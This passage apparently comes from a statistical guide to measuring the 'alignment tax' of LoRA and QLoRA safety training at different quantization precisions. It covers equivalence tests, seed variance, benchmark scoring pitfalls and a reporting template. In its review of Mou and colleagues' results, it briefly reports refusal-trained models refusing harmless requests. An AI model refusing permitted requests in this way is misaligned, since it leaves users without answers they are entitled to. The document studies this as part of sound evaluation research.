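Suppose that at 16 bits, 356 answers get worse and 284 get better. The tax is 0.9 points, with almost the same standard error, and the interaction is again −0.1 points. If the errors are independent, the interaction's standard error is 0.32 × √2, or about 0.45, and its 95% interval is about −1.0 to 0.8. Quantization might therefore have made the tax almost a point smaller or larger. Detecting a true interaction of 0.1 points would take about 1.25 million questions, more than any ordinary benchmark has.

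Adding more questions doesn't fix a mismatched comparison. If the team compared the 16-bit base with the 4-bit aligned model and their results differed on 10% of the questions, the gap of 2.0 points would have a z of about 5.7. That is highly significant, but the gap would still combine the effects of precision and training.

### Showing that a tax is small

Teams often want to report that alignment had no tax, but a non-significant result doesn't establish that. A 50-question test would find no significant tax in most models. To support the claim, a team has to choose a margin, which is the largest loss it would consider unimportant, and show that the true tax falls within it.

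The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). One checks whether the tax is below the upper margin, and the other checks whether it is above the lower margin. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies within the margins.

In the example, the 90% interval for the 4-bit tax is 0.8 ± 0.52, or about 0.3 to 1.3. It excludes zero and lies within a margin of 2 points, so the tax is real and, by that standard, small. With a margin of 1 point, the team couldn't claim equivalence. The 90% interval for the interaction is about −0.8 to 0.6, which fits within 1 point but includes zero. The team can't tell whether the interaction is positive or negative, but if it chose the 1-point margin in advance, it can conclude that the two training effects differ by less than a point.

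Singh gives the number of items an equivalence test needs when the true difference is zero, such as 2,164 for MMLU with a 2-point margin. Singh says these counts give 80% power, but they give only about 60%. The formula uses a z-value of 0.84, which is right for a test with one limit, but an equivalence test can fail at either limit when the true difference is zero. Reaching 80% power takes about 39% more items, or roughly 3,000 for MMLU.

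The number of test items required grows quickly as the true tax approaches the margin. With 8% disagreement and a true tax of 0.8 points, a 2-point margin requires about 3,400 items, while a 1-point margin requires about 124,000.

Equivalence testing also works for graded answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, had another model rate answers to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale and set a margin of 0.3 points beforehand. The NF4 version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed, but a 3-bit version did not. Kaplan also sampled the unmodified model twice to check that the method found no difference between identical models, and included two faster versions with known losses to check that it detected the losses. The second check is needed because a method that can't detect damage would make every model look equivalent.

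### Variation between training runs

The intervals so far describe one trained adapter, which is enough for a team that wants to evaluate the file it is about to release. A claim about the training method also has to account for variation across random seeds, which set the adapter's starting values and the order of the data. In Yuan's preference-training study, described earlier, the loss on one task ranged from 17 to 45 points over eight seeds.

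In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) ran the same LoRA recipe three times to train a model to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. On 1,000 questions, the runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The standard deviation of 4.4 points was larger than the sampling error, and the 7.7-point range was larger than every difference between recipes they had been trying to explain. In the lowest-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so some of the variation may come from formatting.

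By one calculation, detecting a 6.3-point difference between two recipes would take about 11 runs of each, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 of each. An untrained baseline doesn't vary with the training seed, so measuring a recipe's tax against it takes only about half as many runs of that recipe. Measuring the tax against a neutral adapter takes the full number of runs for both the recipe and the neutral adapter.

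Other adapters vary much less. In *AQLoRA* (2026), a study of quantized LoRA training, scores on one small model had a standard deviation of 0.25 points over six seeds. Three runs with the same seed varied by 0.24 because the GPU calculations weren't repeatable, so fixing the seed doesn't remove run-to-run variation. Three runs are also an unreliable measure of spread. In the same study, one method looked significantly less consistent than another after three runs, but a fourth run of each removed the evidence for a difference.

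To include this source in the interval, a team can combine the variances:

SE(method) = √(SE(items)² + s²/k)

Here s is the standard deviation between training runs and k is the number of runs. Suppose the 0.8-point tax were the average of three runs with an s of 0.5 points. The combined standard error would be about 0.43, and the interval would run from just below zero to 1.6. The team would have good evidence that one adapter has a tax but only weak evidence about the method. Even this interval is too narrow, because three runs give only a rough estimate of s.

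Much of the variation cancels when both sides of a comparison use the same adapter. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) retrained preference adapters with three seeds and merged each set in two ways. On one test, each method's scores varied by 3.0 to 3.3 points between seeds, while the difference between the methods had a standard deviation of 0.40. The same cancellation should help when measuring how precision affects the aligned model, since the adapter is identical at 4 and 16 bits.

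Giving two training procedures the same seeds may not narrow the interval for the difference between their scores. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning over 15 shared seeds and found a correlation of −0.36 between their scores, so pairing by seed widened the interval. When comparing an aligned adapter with a neutral one, checking the correlation is safer than assuming it is positive.

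Requantizing a release can add variation to its scores. Singh converted four models with GPTQ and AWQ, using five random samples of calibration text from the same source. For a given model and method, the MMLU score varied by 1.2 to 6.4 points between samples. With this much variation, one conversion of each model can't detect a one-point tax. The team should convert both models with the same several calibration samples and average the differences between their scores.

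### Related questions and repeated answers

The formulas above assume independent questions, but many tests contain groups of related ones. DROP, for instance, asks several questions about each passage, so a model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller calculated the standard error of a real model's DROP score as 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when allowing for the groups. The second figure is a clustered standard error, which is calculated by adding up the deviations within each passage before squaring them.

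When measuring a tax, the team should apply the clustering correction to the differences between the two models' scores, which may be less clustered than the scores. If the correction raised the standard error in the 8,000-question example by half, the 95% interval would become −0.1 to 1.7 and the tax would no longer be significant.

Rewording a question doesn't create an independent one. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote 30 questions for each of two behaviors and six versions of every question. The 180 prompts per behavior count as 30 units, so Kaplan estimates the error by resampling questions, keeping all six versions of each together.

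Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation that comes from which questions are on the test from the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Averaging several sampled answers to each question reduces only the second kind, but this can make much smaller differences between models detectable. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to be significant. Comparing the models question by question (pairing) lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

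The noise floor from repeated runs can't replace the interval, because every run uses the same questions. A model that gives identical answers each time has a noise floor of zero, even on a test of 50 questions. Lowering the temperature to make answers repeatable doesn't remove the uncertainty either. Miller advises against it unless people will use the model at that temperature, since it can change the average score and make scores vary more between questions.

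### Several benchmarks

A team that tests ten benchmarks at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and there is no tax. Holm's method keeps that chance to at most 5%. The team sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of benchmarks, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The 0.8-point tax has a p-value of about 0.011, which would narrowly miss the first threshold of 0.01 if it were the smallest of five. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the correction to every comparison, not just those a user chooses to report.

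Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to draw a single conclusion from several benchmarks. Pooling all the questions works best when the drop in performance is widespread, while testing the benchmark with the clearest drop works best when only one skill is affected. Fisher's method, which combines the separate p-values, is a compromise between the two.

Pooling benchmarks can hide an alignment tax, because a gain in instruction following can cancel a loss in mathematics. In Kaplan's preliminary test of seven behaviors, the overall score didn't move even though two behaviors shifted clearly. A team should therefore report each benchmark separately, whatever overall test it uses. It can claim that there is no important tax on any benchmark only if every one passes its own equivalence test. This requires no further correction for multiple comparisons.

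### Fixing the analysis in advance

These methods leave many choices open, and a team that makes them after seeing the scores can usually find a version that gives the answer it wanted. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* proposes writing down five things first:

1. the comparison and the number of items
2. the significance level and power
3. the assumed disagreement rate, with a reason for it
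4. the minimum detectable effect that follows
5. a promise to keep every answer, and a rule for recalculating if the models disagree more than expected

When measuring an alignment tax, the team should also specify the equivalence margin, the main benchmark, the scoring rule, the treatment of unfinished answers and the number of training runs.

The analysis plan has to state the margin exactly. Singh used a plan fixed beforehand to audit published claims that compressed models match their originals. The plan named a 2-point margin but also mentioned margins stated by the sources. Under the first reading of the plan, 1 of 12 evaluations was too small. A second reading raised the count to 5, and a later ruling lowered it to 4. Singh then returned to the uniform margin and counted 1 of 11.

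### Warning signs

No statistical test can catch a fault that affects one model every time, but some faults can be recognized from the results. Kübler and colleagues measured a 39-point drop for a 4-bit Llama-3.3-70B in vLLM but a much smaller one in the transformers library, which suggested a bug in vLLM. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting answers raised the same model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%. On a public leaderboard, Singh also found quantized models that had answered entirely different questions from their baselines.

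| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The 16-bit aligned model beats a 4-bit baseline | Rounding damage in the baseline hides the tax | Score both models at both precisions |
| The tax and the trained behavior both vanish in the release | Requantization erased the update | Compare refusals in the release with those of the unmerged adapter |
| The two models give identical answers to every question | The adapter didn't load, or the "baseline" contains it | Load a fresh base and count the adapted matrices |
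| Accuracy falls by tens of points at 4 bits | A fault in the engine or conversion | Run the same file in another engine |
| The tax changes greatly with the scoring rule | Training changed the format of the answers | Read the rejected answers from both models |
| Question identifiers don't match | The models took different tests | Score only the shared questions, or run the test again |
| The neutral adapter loses as much as the aligned one | Fine-tuning in general caused the loss, or the control data isn't neutral | Try a second neutral dataset |
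| One training run scores far below the others | Unstable training or a formatting failure | Count missing final answers and train more runs |
| Adding reworded questions makes the interval much narrower | The analysis treats related questions as independent | Cluster by the original question |
| The tax changes sign with new calibration text | The conversion varies more than the tax | Average over several conversions of both models |

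## Judging a published report of an alignment tax

Someone reading a paper can seldom rerun its models, so judging a reported alignment tax mostly means finding out which two models the authors compared. These questions settle most cases:

1. Did the authors run the baseline themselves, or copy its score from a model card?
2. At what precision did each model run?
3. Did the authors merge the adapter, and if so, into which weights?
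4. Which quantizer, engine and scoring program did they use for each model?
5. Did they measure the trained behavior on the same file as the capability?

The baseline is the first thing to check because a copied score can invalidate a comparison even when the precisions match. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) tested models on GSM8K without the chat template, and Llama-3.2-3B solved only 20–24% of the problems, well below its advertised score. A team that tested an aligned model this way and took the baseline from the model card would report a large tax even if training had done no harm.

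Readers should look for the numerical format used in testing, because many papers give only the one used in training. For example, Northen and Wang (2026), in *Bioalignment*, trained QLoRA adapters to make two 3-billion-parameter models view biological solutions to engineering problems more favorably. They specify NF4 for training. For each model, they released both a separate adapter and a full model, but they don't say which produced the benchmark scores. Readers therefore can't answer the second or third question from the label "QLoRA" in a results table.

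The scoring program can matter more than either. Yuan found that partway through preference training, accuracy on the extraction task averaged 61.6% under exact matching and 98.8% when the program accepted "1" for "Item 1". Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a similar problem in a standard program for testing code, which started every answer with a sentence announcing a Python script. This prefix made over-cautious models write code they would otherwise have refused to write, and made reasoning models skip their reasoning. It therefore favored the fully fine-tuned models over the baseline and could hide a tax, so Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed it.

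The last question guards against combining the safety of one model with the capability of another. Northen and Wang's preference score ranged from −0.052 to +0.063 across checkpoints of a single run, so even two checkpoints from the same run can behave differently. Measuring safety and capability on the same file also helps a reader interpret the safety score. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested every checkpoint for accuracy, coherence and safety. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single character, and an automated judge marked many of these answers unsafe. Without the coherence results, a reader would have mistaken these verdicts for a loss of safety.

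### Six studies compared

The table below applies the questions to six studies. Two of them, by Yuan and by Xue and Mirzasoleiman, appeared in earlier sections, and Northen and Wang's is described above. The other three are:

- Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers.
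- Mai (2025), in *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds*, trained Llama 3.2 1B with QLoRA on 2,000 examples from Alpaca. This is instruction tuning without a safety goal.
- *Q-resafe* (2025) examines how quantization and later fine-tuning affect safety, and includes QLoRA among the methods it compares.

| Study | Training | Evaluation details given | What remains open | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
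| Yuan | QLoRA, preference pairs | NF4 for both models, quantizer settings, one scoring program | Version of the quantization library | Matched |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | LoRA and full, refusals | Testing programs, prompts, sampling settings, safety judge | Precision, engine, merged or separate adapter | Undisclosed |
| Mou and colleagues | LoRA and full, refusals and DPO | Sampling settings, scoring rules, safety judge, hardware | Precision, engine, merged or separate adapter | Undisclosed |
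| Northen and Wang | QLoRA, scientific articles | Benchmark names, dates of testing | Precision in testing, testing program, which released file they scored | Undisclosed |
| Mai | QLoRA, instructions | Testing program, hardware, error estimates | Precision in testing, which weights the merge used | Undisclosed |
| *Q-resafe* | QLoRA and other methods | Bit width and file size of each model | How much of the gap between 16-bit and 4-bit models comes from precision | Mismatched, openly |

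"Undisclosed" describes what the papers report about their evaluations and doesn't imply a mistake. A team that trains LoRA on a 16-bit base and loads every model with the same script has a matched comparison and may see no reason to mention it. Mou and colleagues had eight GPUs with 96 gigabytes of memory each, so they had no obvious need to quantize models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Released code can often supply details that the report omits. In a Python repository that uses the Hugging Face libraries, a reader can search for `load_in_4bit`, `torch_dtype` and `merge_and_unload`, and check whether the same function loads the baseline and the trained model.

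A disclosed mismatch in precision can also be reasonable. *Q-realign* quantizes its own fine-tuned model to 8 bits and keeps the competing methods in floating point. Quantization is part of its method, so any capability lost to it counts against the method. In *Q-resafe*, one table reports scores on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, of 66.53 for a 16-bit baseline and 64.10 for a 4-bit QLoRA model. Because the table lists bit widths, a reader can see that the 2.43-point gap includes more than the effect of training.

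Missing details matter less for some claims, such as the main claim of both LoRA papers that adapters preserve capability better than full fine-tuning. When Mou's group trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on refusals alone, its MATH-500 score fell from 71.2% to 60.4% with full fine-tuning and to 70.2% with LoRA. Precision is unlikely to explain a 10-point gap between two trained models of this size.

Their further claim, that LoRA barely reduces performance, depends on much smaller differences. They label any relative change under 2% as approximately no loss. For a score of 70%, a 2% change is 1.4 points, which is about as much as 4-bit storage alone can lower an MMLU score.

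### Putting bounds on one reported loss

When a paper doesn't state the numerical precision, a reader can work out whether its result would hold if the base and adapted models had been evaluated at different precisions. In Mou and colleagues' results, the largest MMLU loss from a LoRA adapter is 3.45 points, for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which fell from 56.81% to 53.36% after refusal training.

Comparing a 16-bit baseline with a 4-bit aligned model would exaggerate the tax most. In the tests of five chat models described earlier, 4-bit bitsandbytes storage lowered MMLU scores by 0.78 to 2.07 points. Those models came from the Llama 2 and Yi families, so using the range here assumes that Mistral responds similarly.

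| Assumed precisions | Adjustment | Training effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| The same for both models | None | 3.5 |
| 16-bit baseline, 4-bit aligned model | Subtract 0.8 to 2.1 | 1.4 to 2.7, at 4 bits |
| The same mismatch, carried over to 16 bits | Also subtract an interaction of −1.7 to +0.3 | 1.1 to 4.3, at 16 bits |
| 4-bit baseline, 16-bit aligned model | Add 0.8 to 2.1 | 4.2 to 5.5, at 16 bits |

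The tax stays positive in every row. The second row needs no assumption about the interaction, because subtracting the baseline's precision effect always leaves the training effect at 4 bits. A reader can treat that figure as the 16-bit tax only by assuming that the interaction is zero. The third row instead uses the range of interactions in the nine earlier Llama 2 comparisons.

Sampling error doesn't change the conclusion much. If the two models disagreed on 14% of the 14,042 MMLU questions, which is the median rate for quantized models, the 95% interval would extend about 0.6 points to either side. The lowest estimate, 1.1 points, would still be above zero. But a much larger precision effect could overturn the result. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model lost 3.18 points, and subtracting that would leave only 0.3.

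Another way to choose the range is to compare adapters trained on a 4-bit base with adapters trained on a 16-bit one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports GSM8K scores of 91.7% and 92.1% for two such versions of a 32-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning. In *AQLoRA*, QLoRA averaged 0.11 points below 16-bit LoRA over repeated runs, but on Llama-3.2-3B the 4-bit methods were 0.5 to 2.3 points below it. Subtracting differences of 0.1 to 2.3 points from the Mistral loss gives an estimate of roughly 1 to 3 points for the loss from the same training on a 16-bit base.

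Precision probably doesn't explain the whole loss, but the scoring rule might. Mou's group counted an MMLU answer as correct only if it began with the right option. Full fine-tuning on refusals lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 54.48% to 9.34%, and full DPO training lowered Mistral's to 0.16%. A model that had lost all its knowledge but still chose an option would score about 25%, so scores this low suggest that the models often failed to answer in the expected form. The researchers did find them refusing harmless requests.

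The untrained Llama model may also have lost marks for format, since full fine-tuning on a mixture of refusals and general data raised its score to 63.41%. Some of Mistral's 3.45-point drop could come from refusals or differently worded answers. A refusal still leaves the user without an answer, but it calls for a different remedy from lost knowledge. Reading the answers marked wrong would show whether the model had refused, worded the answer differently, or got it wrong.

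The same calculation gives a much less certain result for Northen and Wang's Llama model, whose MMLU score went from 62.2% to 62.0%. If they compared a 16-bit baseline with a 4-bit tuned model, training would have raised the score by 0.6 to 1.9 points. If they did the reverse, training would have lowered it by 1.0 to 2.3 points. The paper gives no sign of either mismatch, and a matched comparison would support their conclusion that MMLU barely changed. But matching precisions matters far more for a claim of no tax than for a claim of a large one.

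### When a loss is too large for precision to explain

A reader can rule out precision as the main cause with some confidence when the reported loss is several times larger than any precision loss measured for a similar model, format and test. For example, *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B with an adapter of adjustable strength. The model scored 82.22% on GSM8K at strength 0 and 65.50% at strength 2. Quantizing the instruction-tuned version of the model to 4 bits lowered its GSM8K score by only 0.5 to 1.9 points, so a precision mismatch between the two settings would explain little of the 16.7-point loss.

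Llama-3.1-8B lost just 2.3 points on GSM8K in the same experiment. Subtracting the 0.5 to 1.1 points that its instruction-tuned version lost from 4-bit storage would leave a loss of 1.1 to 1.8 points. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, which is too few to reliably detect an effect that small.

Comparing trained models with one another provides further evidence. In the reasoning-model study by Huang and colleagues, the model trained on flat refusals lost 24 points more than the model trained on refusals with written-out reasoning. If the baseline had run at a higher precision than the trained models, the mismatch would have affected both losses, so it couldn't easily account for the difference between them.

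The study also contains a loss that is too small to interpret. After training on written-out reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 55.56% to 54.55% on GPQA. The test has 198 questions, so the loss is two questions. Changing the batch size could change that many answers, even at the same precision.

For models with at least 7 billion parameters, most of the 4-bit losses on short knowledge and mathematics tests described earlier were under 5 points. A loss of 10 points or more on such a test therefore usually needs an explanation other than 4-bit precision, though a faulty conversion or an engine bug could still be the cause. This rule fails for very small models and for long inputs, where 4-bit losses can be far larger.

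A large loss can also come from using the wrong baseline. Mai's QLoRA model scored 3.71% on GSM8K, against 33.51% for the baseline. That loss is much larger than the 17 points that a model half the size lost from 4-bit storage. Stricter scoring lowered the trained model's score only to 3.11%, so accepting more answer formats made little difference. But 33.51% is surprisingly high for a pretrained model with about a billion parameters. Before attributing the loss to QLoRA, a reader should check whether the baseline was the instruction-tuned version.

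Mai's other large loss is less certain than it looks. Accuracy on MMLU computer-science questions fell from 47% to 34%, with reported errors of 5.02 and 4.76 points. Mai labels these as 95% confidence intervals, but they match the standard errors for a test of 100 questions. Treated as standard errors, they give an unpaired 95% interval for the loss of −0.6 to 26.6 points, which includes zero. Mai reports a significant result from a paired test. This could be right, but a reader would need the individual answers to confirm it.

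### What tools, leaderboards and model cards record

Researchers have most of the missing information when they run the test. The LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source testing program that Mai, Huang's group and several others used, takes the model's precision and any adapter as loading options. Its results file can record those options and the version of each task. If a paper reports only the scores and the program's name, readers can't tell which settings were used, because the program can run a model in bf16 or in 4 bits.

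Even the saved options can mislead, because they list a merge into dequantized NF4 weights as an ordinary bf16 model. The person who made the merge therefore has to disclose the 4-bit rounding.

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which has since closed, listed the precision of each entry and whether its weights were a complete model or an adapter, so readers could look for a baseline at the same precision. The listings didn't show how someone had produced a merged model, or whether it still had the trained behavior.

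A Hugging Face model card can name the base model and label the file as an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. An adapter's configuration file also gives its rank, its α and the matrices it covers. These entries describe the published file, but the scores in the card's text may come from another version, such as the unmerged adapter tested right after training, unless the developer links each score to a file.

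Papers could often report precision by adding one column to their results tables. The tables in *Q-resafe* show every model's bit width and size beside its scores. This would be useful in more papers, because research on adapters tends to vary factors other than precision. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), for example, covers more than 300 experiments with methods such as LoRA and QLoRA, and its three main variables are the data, the alignment technique and the starting model.

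Readers also need details other than precision. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the papers behind two widely cited methods for keeping fine-tuned models safe, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA. The two teams adapted different layers, used different ranks and learning rates, and tested with different harmful questions and judges, so their results would not have been comparable even at the same precision.

### A reporting template

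The template below puts the two models side by side so any mismatch is visible. The entries use the invented scores from earlier sections. Where authors don't know a value, they should write "not recorded".

| Entry | Baseline | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the score | The team's own run | The team's own run |
| Weights | Name and exact revision of the base | Same base, plus the adapter's rank, α and file hash |
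| State of the adapter | None | Separate, or merged into original or dequantized weights |
| Storage format and quantizer | NF4, with block size and library version | Same |
| Format used for multiplication | bf16 | Same |
| Engine and hardware | Name, version, GPU and batch size | Same |
| Prompt and decoding | Template, temperature and output limit | Same |
| Scoring rule | How the program extracts and matches answers | Same |
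| Capability score | 63.8% | 63.0% |
| Harmful requests refused, same file | 40% | 90% |
| Answers changed by a restart | Number out of 8,000 | Number out of 8,000 |

Below the table, the authors should give the number of questions that only one model got right, the tax with its interval, and the number of training runs. A model card with less room could fit the essentials into a short note:

> The alignment tax was 0.8 points (95% interval 0.2 to 1.4) on 8,000 questions, of which 352 went from right to wrong and 288 from wrong to right. Both models used the same NF4 base, engine and scoring program, with the adapter unmerged. Refusals of harmful requests, measured on the same file, rose from 40% to 90%. These results come from one training run and do not cover 16-bit or requantized versions.
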